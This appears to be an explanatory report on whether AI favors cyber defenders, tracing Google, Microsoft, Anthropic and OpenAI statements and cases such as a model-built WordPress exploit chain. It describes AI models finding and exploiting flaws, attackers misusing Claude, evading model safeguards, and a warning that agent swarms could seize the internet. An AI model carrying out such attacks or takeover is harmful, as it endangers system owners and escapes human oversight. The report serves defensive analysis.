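# Frontier AI companies' public positions on whether AI favors cyber defenders

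## What it means for AI to favor cyber defenders

Cyber defenders keep computer systems secure. They include programmers who maintain software, security staff at companies and public bodies, and anyone who runs a website. Attackers break into those systems for money, for espionage or to do damage. Both groups use AI, and since 2024 the frontier AI companies, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have said publicly which group they expect it to help more. Google wrote in 2024 that AI could give defenders a decisive advantage. By 2026 companies were also warning of a short "defenders' window", when defenders have strong AI tools but most attackers do not yet.

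To judge such statements, a reader needs to know roughly how attackers break in through software flaws and what different things "AI favors defenders" can mean.

### One flaw from discovery to repair

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its configuration that an attacker could use. The US standards agency NIST also counts weak security procedures in its glossary entry *vulnerability*. An exploit is the working code, or the series of steps, that uses a vulnerability to cause a break-in or crash. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* explains that finding vulnerabilities and building exploits are separate skills, and that an attacker needs both. If a program mishandles its memory, for example, finding the vulnerability means noticing the error, and building the exploit means working out the precise input that makes the program run an outsider's commands.

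A case from July 2026 involved both skills. Adam Kues, a security researcher, gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra a copy of the code of WordPress, the software behind roughly a third of the web, and told it to look for a way to take over a site without logging in. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Build WordPress Exploit Using OpenAI's GPT*, Kues removed the version history so that the model could not cheat and let it run up to four agents for at least six hours. The model soon found two vulnerabilities that together let a stranger read a site's database. It spent about four more hours on the exploit, a long chain of steps from there to full control of the site. The whole run took about ten hours and cost about $25 in computing. Exploit brokers reportedly pay up to $500,000 for one like it.

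Such a flaw is a zero-day as long as the people who could fix it don't know about it. An attacker who finds it first can use it for as long as it stays secret. Kues's employer, Searchlight Cyber, had encountered this a few months earlier, according to its *wp2shell* (2026). Its researchers used AI models to find several vulnerabilities in cPanel, a control panel for web hosting, but attackers had started exploiting one of them two months before. The hosting company KnownHost saw attempts as early as February 23, 2026, about 64 days before cPanel's public advisory, according to Webhosting.today's *The cPanel zero day was active for 64 days before anyone knew* (2026), though that date conflicts with at least one other public statement on the case.

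Kues reported the WordPress flaws privately and waited for a fix, a practice called coordinated disclosure. The wait is limited to give the software's maintainer a reason to hurry. Project Zero, Google's team of vulnerability researchers, allows 90 days for a fix and a further 30 for users to install it (Willis, 2025). Anthropic, citing the pace and scale of AI discovery, plans to shorten its own 90-day deadline for flaws it reports on or after January 1, 2027. Under its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, it will aim to publish the more serious flaws after 30 days and the rest after 45, or once a patch is out if that comes sooner. It will generally hold back full technical details for 30 days after a patch.

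Attackers can also get ahead of defenders during the wait. Other people may find the same flaw. When WordPress (2026) released its fix, it thanked a second team for reporting one of the two vulnerabilities in Kues's chain, and the next finder could just as easily be a criminal. Details of a flaw can also leak. The Hacker News' *PHP Issues Emergency Patches for Two Critical PHP2Shell RCE Flaws* (2026) reports that in October 2026, details of two critical flaws in PHP, the language most of WordPress is written in, got out a day before the fixes did.

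WordPress released its patch on July 17. A patch changes software to remove a vulnerability, and it protects only those who install it. It initially increases the risk for everyone else, because anyone can compare the new code with the old to find the vulnerability. The flaw is then an N-day, meaning that it is public but still unpatched on many systems. In *Ninety minutes*, Jong (2026) recorded the first attacks about an hour and a half after the release, and three hours after the fix appeared in WordPress's public development code. His company, Patchstack, blocked more than 65,000 attempts from over 1,500 internet addresses in the following days. Patchstack's data show how quickly attackers moved, but not how many sites they took over, because the company counted only attempts it stopped. Wordfence, another security company, dates its first suspicious requests to the same evening in *wp2shell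 Aftermath* (2026), but says researchers may have sent some of them. Reports of mass exploitation came on July 19. On July 21, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added both flaws to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers have exploited, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *WordPress security advisory (AV26-723)* (2026).

Millions of separate site owners are responsible for the last step, installing the patch. WordPress took the unusual step of forcing automatic updates, which reached many sites at once, but according to Searchlight Cyber, millions stayed vulnerable. Large organizations can be much slower. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) summarizes the latest yearly study of data breaches by the telecoms company Verizon. The median time to fully patch a vulnerability was 43 days, up from 32 the year before. Organizations had completely fixed only 26% of the flaws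 on CISA's list, down from 38%. The data end in October 2025, so the backlog was already growing before the surge in AI-assisted discovery began to add to it.

Software flaws are only one of the ways attackers get into a system. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) reports that they were the entry point in 31% of the breaches studied, overtaking stolen credentials for the first time. More than two-thirds of the breaches began some other way, such as with a stolen password or a deceptive phone call. A company that used AI to fix every bug in its code could still be breached in these ways.

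### The defender's dilemma

An attacker needs only one of these openings, on any one of millions of sites. This is the basis of the defender's dilemma, the claim that a defender must succeed every time while an attacker needs to succeed only once. Google's *Secure, Empower, Advance* (2024) proposed that AI could reverse the dilemma. The paper attributes the dilemma to the internet's design, which moved information without protecting it, to software that grows more complex every year, and to three asymmetries between attackers and defenders.

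One disadvantage for defenders is a lack of resources. Millions of organizations hold something worth stealing, and most of them have no IT staff, let alone a security specialist. Google questions whether a small accounting or construction firm can defend itself against a determined attacker.

Defenders also have to divide their attention more than attackers do. A large company can afford specialists, but it has more systems to watch, more alerts than its staff can sort through, and dozens of kinds of attack to prepare for. An attacker can put all its effort into one target, pick the weakest, or wait for someone to make a mistake.

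The third asymmetry is in information. Attackers who find a zero-day in common software can keep it secret and use it for years. Fixes often leave similar flaws in place. More than 40% of the zero-days Google discovered in 2022 were variants of previously reported vulnerabilities.

Even those who invoke the dilemma have reservations about it. Google calls the sayings about it "poorly constructed and often over-simplified", and Phil Venables, who was head of security at Google Cloud in 2024, told Cybersecurity Dive that it was a "classic truism, if not cliche". The asymmetries are more useful than the slogan because each is a matter of degree, and AI could widen or narrow it. For example, a $25 search for flaws narrows the information gap if the maintainer runs it but widens it if a criminal does.

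### Four claims in one phrase

A company that says AI favors defenders may be making any of four claims, and evidence for one can be irrelevant to another.

The simplest meaning is that defenders are ahead today. In its 2024 paper, Google gives defenders a "(tenuous) advantage today" in a passage about the data available for training security models, but elsewhere describes them as outmatched. Google's more recent policy page, *How AI Can Reverse the Defender’s Dilemma*, states that AI already helps to detect and fix vulnerabilities "in seconds". That speed applies to one stage of the process and does little for a user whose organization takes 43 days to install the fix.

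Others accept that attackers may have the advantage for now but expect defenders to come out ahead eventually. Anthropic's researchers took this position in April 2026, when the company announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with exceptional hacking ability. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) argue that the transitional period may favor attackers but that the technology will help defenders more in the long run, according to daily.dev's summary of their post, *Claude Mythos Preview*. The transitional period is the time between the arrival of strong cyber models and a new stable balance between attack and defense. Such a forecast is hard to prove wrong unless it includes a date. Venables gave one in 2024, when he predicted that defenders would gain a significant margin within three to five years, or between 2027 and 2029.

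Many statements are also conditional, including most of Google's paper. Google wrote that AI can remove the root causes of insecurity "if we seize the moment", but that success is "by no means assured" and that without careful steering the result could be another arms race. Its conditions include pooling security data so that defenders have better models than attackers, and rules that neither restrict AI in critical infrastructure nor let users opt out of AI security functions. A conditional claim is hard to disprove, because if attackers come out ahead, the company can say that governments or firms failed to do their part. Outsiders can still check whether the steps would work and whether anyone is taking them.

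The remaining claim is that well-resourced defenders may pull ahead while hospitals and small firms do not. In 2024, Google expected nearly the opposite. It reasoned that every attacker has at least some skill while many small organizations have none, so AI that gives each of them a capable security expert should help the weakest most. The WordPress case partly supports both views. Searchlight Cyber warned its own customers two days before the patch existed. Wordfence gave paying customers firewall protection on the day of the patch and scheduled the same protection for free users 30 days later, four weeks after the reports of mass exploitation. But the forced update was free for site owners and required no expertise from them.

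Two companies can therefore appear to disagree when they are talking about different periods, conditions or defenders. Google wrote in 2024 that AI-powered discovery of vulnerabilities and exploits would benefit defenders more than attackers. In 2026, Anthropic's researchers wrote that attackers may have the advantage. Google was describing where the technology could lead if governments and companies followed its advice, while Anthropic's researchers were warning about the transition. The two companies agree about the long run.

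### What the companies offer as evidence

The evidence in the companies' public statements and conduct falls into six kinds:

- Arguments from the structure of attack and defense, such as Google's reasoning that novices gain more from AI than experts do.
- Controlled tests of what a model can do, such as those of Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*.
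- Results from bug-finding agents, AI systems such as Google's Big Sleep that search real code for vulnerabilities on their own.
- Misuse reports, in which a company describes people it caught using AI for attacks.
- Accounts of break-ins by a company's own models, usually in the course of testing.
- Decisions about access, such as Anthropic's choice to keep Mythos Preview from the public and give it to about 50 partners, which Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* describes.

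Most of these companies also have a commercial interest in whether the public believes AI favors defenders, because they sell security products or market their models for security work. Google does so in the 2024 paper, and Anthropic's *Defense at the pace threats now demand* does so for Claude.

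## What Google and Microsoft have said

Google and Microsoft both announced plans on AI and security in the same week of February 2024, just before the Munich Security Conference, an annual meeting of government leaders on international security. On February 14, Microsoft and OpenAI published research on how attackers were using ChatGPT, along with pledges on safe AI use. Google announced an "AI Cyber Defense Initiative" the next day, according to VentureBeat's *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI make AI security pledges ahead of Munich Security Conference*. Since then, Microsoft has largely continued to focus on what attackers are doing and Google on what defenders could gain, although by mid-2026 Google was also warning strongly about attackers.

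### Google's forecast in 2024

*Secure, Empower, Advance*, which Google launched at the conference, called AI "the best opportunity to upend the Defender's Dilemma" and give defenders a decisive advantage. Phil Venables of Google Cloud, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Warns Unfair AI Rules Could Empower Hackers, Harming Defense*, spoke of a chance to "finally tilt the cybersecurity balance from attackers to cyber defenders". His wording implies that attackers were ahead at the time.

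Google had tracked attackers' interest in AI since at least 2019 and found that their use of it in break-ins was still "limited and primarily related to social engineering", meaning tricks that get people to hand over passwords or money. AI was already useful to Google's own defenders. In Google's tests, its Gemini model fixed 15% of the bugs that one type of automated testing tool had found, which came to hundreds of patches. Google's incident analysts finished their work in about half the time with generative AI. These figures are weak evidence about which side gains more, because Google did not compare them with what the same models could do for an attacker.

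The forecast also depends on defenders having better access to AI than attackers. In a roadmap at the end of the paper, Google describes a future in which AI systems find vulnerabilities more thoroughly than attackers do and can apply the fixes automatically. Attackers can also use new tools, but "their access to AI technology is worse than defenders". The WordPress case matches only part of this picture. Many sites received the fix automatically, but the AI search that found the flaws was cheap enough for attackers too.

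Google made three recommendations for reaching that goal. One was to make AI systems secure from the start. Google expected attackers to target the ordinary software around a model more often than the model itself, and wanted developers to protect both. It also wrote that using autonomous systems for defense "will be mandatory in the future". Google thought people should be able to audit and stop such systems, but that rules should require a human in the loop only where the risk justifies it.

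Google's most political recommendation was to "empower defenders over attackers". It warned that some proposed rules would "bind the hands of cyber defenders but leave attacker use of the technology unconstrained". A ban on training models with large public datasets, for instance, would stop only those who obey the law. Letting users opt out of AI security functions would endanger other people on the same network, much as turning off automatic updates does today. Google also wanted power companies, public agencies and other heavily targeted organizations to be able to buy AI security tools faster.

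The point about opt-outs is a good one, because an attacker can use one compromised account to reach others. The point about training data is harder to separate from Google's business, since Google trains general-purpose models and would benefit from that freedom whatever happened to security. The overall argument also has a gap, because the roadmap depends on attackers having worse AI than defenders, while most of Google's policy proposals are about keeping AI available to defenders. Google wrote that developers must keep attackers from stealing or misusing the models, but it did not explain in any detail how.

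Finally, Google recommended more research into defense. It said new attacks on AI systems appeared every week and asked for comparable work on protecting those systems and on using AI to protect older systems. It pointed to the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the US military research agency DARPA to build AI that finds and fixes flaws in open-source code.

Google called AI "not a silver bullet" and wrote that networks able to repair themselves completely did not yet exist and would take a long time to develop. It expected AI to strengthen attackers with few resources, as ready-made hacking toolkits such as Metasploit had, but predicted that defenders would gain more.

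### Google's warnings in 2026

In January 2025, Google came closest to claiming that defenders were already ahead. On January 29, Google (2025) released a piece on AI and national security by Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, along with policy recommendations and research on how attackers were misusing AI. TelecomTalk's *US Must Act Now to Protect AI Leadership and National Security* summarized his view as "currently have the upper hand" for defenders, but that is the outlet's wording and so is weak evidence of how firmly Walker put it. By that summer Google had returned to a conditional claim, writing in *A summer of security*, published shortly before the final of the AI Cyber Challenge, that new advances could be "game-changing, but what we do next matters".

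A year later, people at Google framed the issue differently within the same week. On February 11, 2026, Rosenblatt (2026), the security editor at Google Cloud, introduced an interview on the company's blog, *How AI can boost defenders*, by asking whether attackers "have the upper hand, and if so, for how long?" On February 17, after that year's Munich conference, Walker (2026) wrote in *Resilience in the AI era* that "defenders who use AI gain an advantage".

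Walker's sentence covers only defenders who use AI, so it is consistent with some defenders pulling ahead while others do not. His reason is that the tools let defenders do things they could not do before, which compares them with their own past and not with attackers. His example is LetsData, a Ukrainian startup that uses AI to scan millions of media and social media posts for early signs of influence campaigns. This is a real gain for the people doing the scanning, but it does not involve protecting computers from attack. Elsewhere in the post, he describes attackers as innovating at "breakneck speed" and hopes that cooperation can "turn the tide", which seems to imply that defenders are losing and so conflicts with his claim that they are ahead.

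By May, Google's security business was describing attackers as faster than defenders. Francis deSouza, Google Cloud's chief operating officer, wrote in *Introducing Google AI Threat Defense to help you outpace the adversary* (2026) that criminals were using AI to find weaknesses "faster than cybersecurity teams can manually fix them", and that attacks that once took weeks could now take hours or days. He was announcing a product, and the page invites readers to contact the sales team. In July, Google made much the same case in a white paper, *Combating AI-driven threats* (2026), writing that patching by hand was "no longer sustainable" against threats that can identify thousands of vulnerabilities in minutes.

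Both statements compare attackers who use AI with defenders who do not. If they are right, organizations that still patch by hand are falling behind attackers. But neither statement addresses which side AI helps more when both use it, which was the subject of the 2024 forecast. Google had also expected in 2024 that small organizations without security staff would gain the most from AI, but in 2026 it said that organizations without AI defenses would fall behind.

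In 2026, Google published a second policy paper, *Securing the Future*. It still starts from the defender's dilemma, but it treats autonomous defense as urgent, whereas the 2024 paper had placed it in the future. As evidence, it cites a fall in the time to first exploit (how long attackers take to start using a vulnerability) from 1.3 years in 2020 to 1.6 days in 2026.

This kind of comparison can exaggerate the fall. If it groups vulnerabilities by the year they became public, those from 2026 have had less than a year to be exploited, so the 2026 figure leaves out any that attackers first use later, while the 2020 figure can include flaws first exploited years after disclosure. Such averages also leave out the many vulnerabilities that nobody ever exploits. The comparison starts in 2020, before AI models could build working exploits, so it cannot show by itself how much of the change is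 due to AI. A fall is still believable, since the WordPress attacks began within hours of the patch and Microsoft has reported a similar shortening from its own data.

Google kept its forecast as its warnings grew. Its policy page on the defender's dilemma still describes a "once-in-a-generation moment to change the dynamics of cyberspace for the better", in a sentence copied from the end of the 2024 paper.

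### Microsoft's account of both sides

Microsoft's main public statement on whether AI favors defenders is its Digital Defense Report, a yearly account of the attacks its products and staff have detected. In the 2025 and 2026 editions, Microsoft executives say AI is speeding up both attackers and defenders. They don't clearly say which side benefits more, and Microsoft has made no forecast like Google's.

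Amy Hogan-Burney and Igor Tsyganskiy, two senior security executives, opened the 2025 edition by calling the period "a defining moment in cybersecurity". Microsoft (2025) also included their statement in its summary for governments. Much of that year's news was about ordinary crime. Microsoft's *Extortion and ransomware drive over half of cyberattacks* (2025) reports that attackers tried to steal data in 80% of the incidents its teams investigated, and that at least 52% of attacks with a known motive involved extortion or ransomware, while only 4% were purely espionage.

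The 2025 report gave evidence that AI helps both attackers and defenders. Malware could now change its tactics during an attack to get past security systems, while Microsoft's AI defenses had cut response times from hours to seconds, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Attacks Surge as Microsoft Process 100 Trillion Signals Daily*. The same article reports that multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity besides a password and does not need AI, still stopped more than 99% of unauthorized login attempts, but many organizations had not adopted it.

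Microsoft sounded more worried in 2026. That spring, during RSAC, a large security conference, it published *Threat actor abuse of AI accelerates from tool to cyberattack surface* (2026). It wrote that the barrier to launching sophisticated attacks "has collapsed", and that a motivated individual could now do what had once taken the resources of a state or an organized criminal group. It also wrote that people were typically still directing these attacks, and that attackers' techniques had not fundamentally changed.

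The post's main figure is about phishing, the use of deceptive messages to steal passwords or install malware. Microsoft reported that 54% of recipients clicked when attackers used AI, compared with roughly 12% in more traditional campaigns. It calls this a 450% increase, but 54 is 4.5 times 12, which is an increase of 350%. Microsoft does not explain how it matched the two groups, so some of the difference could be because more skilled attackers adopted AI sooner. A click also doesn't always lead to a break-in. Even so, a gap that large would be hard to dismiss, and phishing affects even organizations whose software has no unpatched flaws.

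The 2026 Digital Defense Report followed on October 1 and covers July 2025 to June 2026. In the full report's opening statement, Terrell Cox, a deputy head of security, and Mike Yeh, a deputy general counsel, wrote that AI was accelerating work "across both offense and defense" and had compressed the security cycle "from days to minutes" (Microsoft, 2026). In the company's online summary, *2026 Digital Defense Report* (Microsoft, 2026), Tanmay Ganacharya and Wes Malaby, who work on its security products and research, described the change for parts of an attack as "days to seconds". These phrases are better read as describing a trend than as measurements.

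The wording is mostly balanced, but it presents attackers' gains as current and defenders' gains as possible. In the list of ten takeaways published with the report, Microsoft (2026) writes that AI "is compressing attack timelines" and making attackers faster and more autonomous, while the same capabilities "can strengthen defense". Cox and Yeh likewise write that attackers have already gained speed and scale, and that defenders can gain them too if they prepare.

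Journalists took this to mean that attackers are ahead. According to Coker (2026), in *Microsoft: AI Cuts Post-Compromise Attack Time to Minutes*, Microsoft said that attackers are gaining AI's advantages first and that defenders must close the gap. *Microsoft warnt* (2026), from the German technology site WinFuture, likewise reported that attackers currently benefit from AI faster than defenders do. Both are paraphrasing, and no such sentence appears in the opening statement or the ten takeaways. The inference is fair, but it is about who has benefited sooner, and Microsoft could hold that view while expecting defenders to catch up.

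Microsoft has given some sign that it expects defenders to come out ahead after the transitional period, as Anthropic's researchers do. Microsoft (2026) hosts a summary of the report for security chiefs by Alex Zold, an employee. According to Zold, the report predicts that the number of known but unpatched vulnerabilities will rise sharply for several years before eventually declining. This is the closest Microsoft comes to the researchers' view, but it is a weaker claim, because having fewer unpatched flaws would help defenders without necessarily putting them ahead. The predicted decline also has no date.

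The predicted rise has already begun. Ganacharya and Malaby report that the CVE list, the standard public catalog of known vulnerabilities, gained nearly 40,000 entries in the first half of 2026. Zold estimates a record 72,000 for the full year, somewhat less than double the half-year figure. The increase is partly good news, because each entry means that somebody found a flaw and made it public, often so that users could fix it. It becomes dangerous when organizations cannot install the fixes as fast as they arrive.

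Meanwhile, attackers are getting faster at using newly public information about flaws. Zold's summary gives a median time of under 24 hours from discovery of a flaw in the wild to a working attack. Between November 2025 and May 2026, CISA added more than 110 vulnerabilities to its list of exploited flaws, most of them within a week of disclosure. Microsoft's red team, which attacks systems to test them, argues that as AI makes it easier to find a flaw by analyzing its patch, how fast customers install patches matters more than whether a patch exists.

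Microsoft's data on how break-ins begin moved in the same direction. Coker reports that the share that began with an attack on an application exposed to the internet rose from 15% to 24% in a year, and the share that began with phishing rose from 7% to 23%. Coker calls AI a likely cause of the first increase and a likely partial cause of the second, but the figures don't show whether attackers used AI. Some of the rise in phishing may also reflect how Microsoft sorted its cases, since other social engineering fell from 15% to 7% over the same period. If the two categories do not overlap, their combined share rose from 22% to 30%.

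Other parts of the report are less alarming. Microsoft says that attacks AI runs largely on its own are still rare, and that people still direct most complex break-ins in a meaningful way. When its testers target the systems that control who can log in to what, most of what they exploit "has nothing to do with AI". The usual problem is a longstanding one in which too many accounts have permanent access to things they rarely need.

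According to Zold's summary, open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's controls, are about seven months behind closed models at orchestrating attacks. A company that gave a strong closed model only to defenders might therefore expect attackers to have a similar one within a year. The lag is an average over past models, and it could shrink or grow. Attackers could also have one sooner by stealing a closed model or getting around its safeguards.

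### What changed between 2024 and late 2026

Evidence about attackers has changed the most. In early 2024, Google described their use of AI in break-ins as limited. By the second half of 2026, Microsoft was tracking intrusions in which AI agents carried out much of the attack. Some shared elements with JADEPUFFER, which Zold's summary calls the first documented automated ransomware extortion attack. Google's prediction that AI would strengthen attackers with few resources looks sound, and Microsoft's remark about the collapsed barrier comes close to confirming it. Neither company has yet offered comparable confirmation of the other half of the prediction, that defenders would gain more.

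Both companies' statements have also become more urgent. Google used to describe autonomous defense as a long-term goal and now describes it as an urgent need, and Microsoft tells security teams to prepare for a world in which both sides work "at machine speed". Both have concluded from the bad news that defenders need more AI, not that AI is a net harm to security, and both sell AI security tools. Their advice could still be right. If attackers have AI whatever defenders do, a defender is probably better off with it than without it, even if AI favors attackers overall. A recommendation to buy AI defenses is therefore poor evidence about whether AI favors attackers or defenders.

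Google and Microsoft ask governments for different but compatible things. Google's main concern in 2024 was that rules would slow defenders down, and at Munich in 2026 Walker was still asking for faster procurement. Microsoft focuses more on restraining attackers and the states behind them, and calls for "clearer rules, credible accountability, and sustained cooperation".

Google's position is easier to test because Venables's forecast can be checked by 2029, while Microsoft has published nothing that would be clearly wrong by a given year. Microsoft does suggest a better way to measure progress, advising security teams to report how much they have reduced their exposure and how quickly they deal with a new threat, instead of counting the patches they install. Anyone could compare those figures with the speed of attackers to see which was improving faster. For now, the nearest comparison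 is between Verizon's median of 43 days for a full patch and the single-digit number of days that Microsoft gives for the gap between disclosure and exploitation. This comparison favors attackers, but it sets the typical patching time against only those flaws that attackers chose to exploit.

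## What Anthropic and OpenAI have said

Anthropic and OpenAI both expect AI to help defenders more than attackers in the end, and both warn that attacks will get worse before then. In autumn 2025, both companies mostly described helping defenders as a goal and did not make this forecast. Both adopted it in April 2026, the month Anthropic announced a model that could build working exploits as well as find flaws.

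### Anthropic's inflection point

On October 3, 2025, Anthropic wrote that AI had reached an "inflection point" in cybersecurity and that progress from there could be fast. *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025) gave two lines of evidence. One came from the AI Cyber Challenge, the DARPA contest that Google had pointed to in 2024. Teams used language models, including Anthropic's Claude, to search millions of lines of code. They found the flaws planted for the contest and real ones that nobody had known about, and patched some of them.

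The other evidence came from attackers Anthropic had caught using Claude. One criminal had used it to build a large data extortion scheme that would previously have taken a team. A group that resembled known Chinese espionage groups had used it in increasingly complex operations, including some against telecommunications networks.

This was good evidence that AI had become useful to both attackers and defenders, but it could not show which side gained more, because results from a contest can't be compared directly with a handful of caught attackers. Anthropic did not claim otherwise. It wrote that "we should not cede the cyber advantage derived from AI to attackers and criminals", which implies that either side could still gain the advantage.

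Anthropic was also trying to influence the outcome through training. A small research team had worked on making Claude Sonnet 4.5 better at finding flaws, patching them and testing simulated networks for weaknesses. The team avoided work on skills that clearly favor attackers, such as advanced exploitation and writing malware. But a company may not be able to separate defensive skills from offensive ones. According to the same post, Claude's hacking skills had until then been by-products of its general improvement. Six months later, Carlini and colleagues reported that Mythos Preview had also learned to build exploits without explicit training, and that the improvements that made it better at patching also made it better at attacking.

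In a February 2026 post released with Claude Opus 4.6, Carlini, Lucas and colleagues wrote that evidence since October had reinforced Anthropic's view that things were moving quickly. They had used the model to find more than 500 serious flaws in open-source software, and urged defenders to secure as much code as possible "while the window exists". They also warned that the usual 90 days for coordinated disclosure might not suit the speed and volume of AI discovery. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, called the situation "a race between defenders and attackers" in Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026).

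In March, Anthropic went further and said that defenders had "the advantage" because Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them. It had just found this in work with Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. The reasoning is that a defender can fix a flaw without building an exploit for it, while an attacker needs one. Opus 4.6 turned Firefox flaws into exploits in only two cases across several hundred attempts, which cost about $4,000. Both exploits worked only in a test version of the browser that lacked some of its usual protections.

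The reasoning is sound for an attacker who relies on the model for everything, but a skilled attacker could still have Claude find the flaw and then build the exploit by hand. The finding is therefore better evidence about one model than about the balance between attackers and defenders. Anthropic also wrote that the gap between finding and exploiting flaws was unlikely to last very long, and that it would need further safeguards if a future model closed the gap.

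### The leaked draft and Mythos Preview

The gap closed about a month later. The first public sign was a draft blog post that Anthropic accidentally leaked in late March. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* attributes the leak to human error and a misconfigured content management system. In the draft, Anthropic described Mythos Preview as "a step change" and as a sign of coming models that could exploit vulnerabilities in ways that "far outpace the efforts of defenders".

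This is Anthropic's most pessimistic known wording on the subject, but it was a draft, and the prediction was about a coming wave of models, not just Mythos Preview. It also did not indicate how long attackers would stay ahead.

Anthropic announced the model on April 7 and gave selected organizations early access through a program called Project Glasswing. On the launch page, *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic wrote that such abilities would soon spread, perhaps to developers who were not committed to using them safely, and that the fallout "could be severe". But it also saw "reason for optimism" because the same abilities could find and fix flaws, and it hoped to give defenders "a durable advantage".

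The launch page also has Anthropic's clearest explanation of why defenders had to hurry. The company expected that defending the world's computer infrastructure might take years, while AI could advance substantially within months.

Carlini and colleagues described the two stages in more detail the same day. In their view, the advantage goes to whoever gets the most out of the tools. At first, that could be attackers if AI companies release such models carelessly. Eventually, the researchers expect defenders to use their resources more efficiently and fix bugs before new code ships, much as earlier automated testing tools ended up helping defenders more than attackers. They add that the transitional period "may be tumultuous regardless".

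Of the two short-term predictions, only an advantage for attackers depends on careless releases, since turbulence is likely even if every company is careful. Anthropic controls only its own releases, so a single careless competitor could give attackers the advantage Anthropic hopes to prevent. Later in the post, the researchers drop the conditions and write that they expect defense to "dominate" in the long run and the transition to be "fraught".

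Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to find a way to take over a program remotely, and after running overnight it had produced a complete, working exploit. In a repeat of the Firefox test, the model produced working exploits 181 times. The researchers argued that attacks in 2026 were still basically similar to those of 2006, and that models able to find and exploit flaws at scale could upset this fairly stable balance between attackers and defenders. They advised defenders to practice with the models already on sale, install updates faster and plan for flaws in old software that its maker no longer supports. They thought computer security would eventually need to be rebuilt from the ground up.

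Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Platformer that defenders had "something like six months" before open-weight models caught up at finding bugs. After that, he said, every ransomware gang could find and exploit bugs at little cost and without leaving traces for the police. He was less sure about the long run. He said the pool of bugs to fix would be huge but finite if AI had moved just past human ability, but the work might never end if every new model found kinds of bugs nobody had imagined.

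Anthropic's long-run forecast is much more plausible in the first case. Carlini and colleagues lean toward that case, writing that there are "only so many classes of vulnerabilities" and that Mythos Preview combined known techniques rather than inventing new ones. But the second point describes only one model, and they expect later models to be considerably better.

Platformer's writer, who disclosed having a fiancé at Anthropic, mentioned the common criticism that AI companies' warnings about their own products can amount to marketing. Chris Meserole also challenged Anthropic's account. He runs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. In *The AI Security Landscape*, his testimony to a US House subcommittee, Meserole (2026) argued that the abilities of Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 followed a longstanding trend and should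 not have come as a surprise.

Carlini and colleagues had described "a substantial leap", while Meserole gave evidence of a trend. The two accounts are compatible, because Meserole's evidence is about writing software and finding flaws, and the biggest change Anthropic reported was in building exploits. An exploit needs every step to work, so a model that improves steadily at the required skills can still go from almost always failing to often succeeding.

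### Anthropic's later warnings

In May 2026, Anthropic explained the danger more specifically in an update also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026). It wrote that progress in software security used to depend on how quickly people could find vulnerabilities, and now depended on how quickly they could verify, report and patch them. It described an interim period in which people find flaws quickly but patch them slowly. This period is partly a result of defenders' own success, because finding a flaw with AI protects nobody until someone fixes it. Anthropic also admitted that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of models like Mythos Preview. It was still "confident" that the project could help bring about a world with far less hacking.

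On June 2, Anthropic predicted in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that many other AI companies would have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027, and might release them without safeguards. Attacks could then become much more frequent and less predictable. The prediction looked reasonable from the start, since Meserole was already naming an OpenAI model alongside Mythos Preview two days later, though OpenAI was only one of the many competitors Anthropic expected.

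Anthropic estimated in the same post that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools, while Project Glasswing had about 200 members after the expansion. The company hoped that its efforts, if they succeeded, would lead to "a permanent advantage for defenders", a stronger phrase than the "durable advantage" of April.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, sounded more alarmed. In a policy essay that summer, he wrote that frontier models now posed "very real risks" to cybersecurity and could disrupt financial systems and critical infrastructure, according to Free Press Journal. In September, he warned that in six months to a year, AI might be able to use a swarm of agents to seize control of the whole internet, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Give Safety Measures*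 (2026). He wanted the industry to give safety measures time to catch up. In that warning, he did not predict that anyone would use AI this way or that defenders would be unable to stop it.

In August, Anthropic gave its own assessment of the first six months. In *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), it wrote that Project Glasswing had given defenders "a window of time" to fix flaws before similar models reached attackers or the general public. It also promised $35 million in credits for securing open-source software.

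Anthropic (2026) was less positive on October 8, acknowledging that its partners had found many vulnerabilities but that "we haven’t yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk". It launched what it called a long-term commitment to help defenders, starting with open-source projects and critical infrastructure such as power grids and water systems. The admission is somewhat more credible because Anthropic had an incentive to present the project as a success. It doesn't contradict the forecast that defenders will win eventually, but it suggests that a head start of several months was too short. Anthropic did not say what a sufficient reduction would be, so it is hard to judge how far short the project fell.

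### OpenAI's goal becomes a plan

OpenAI started with a modest claim when it introduced its bug-finding agent in October 2025. *Introducing Aardvark* describes the daunting task of finding and patching vulnerabilities before adversaries find them, and says OpenAI is working "to tip that balance in favor of defenders". It also calls the agent "a new defender-first model". These statements of intent in a product announcement imply that the balance did not yet favor defenders, and they do not predict when it would.

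In *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (December 10, 2025), OpenAI said it was planning as though each new model could reach the "High" level of cyber ability in its Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling dangerous abilities. A model reaches that level if it can either build working zero-day exploits for remote attacks on well-defended systems or give meaningful help with complex, stealthy break-ins meant to cause real-world effects at companies or industrial sites.

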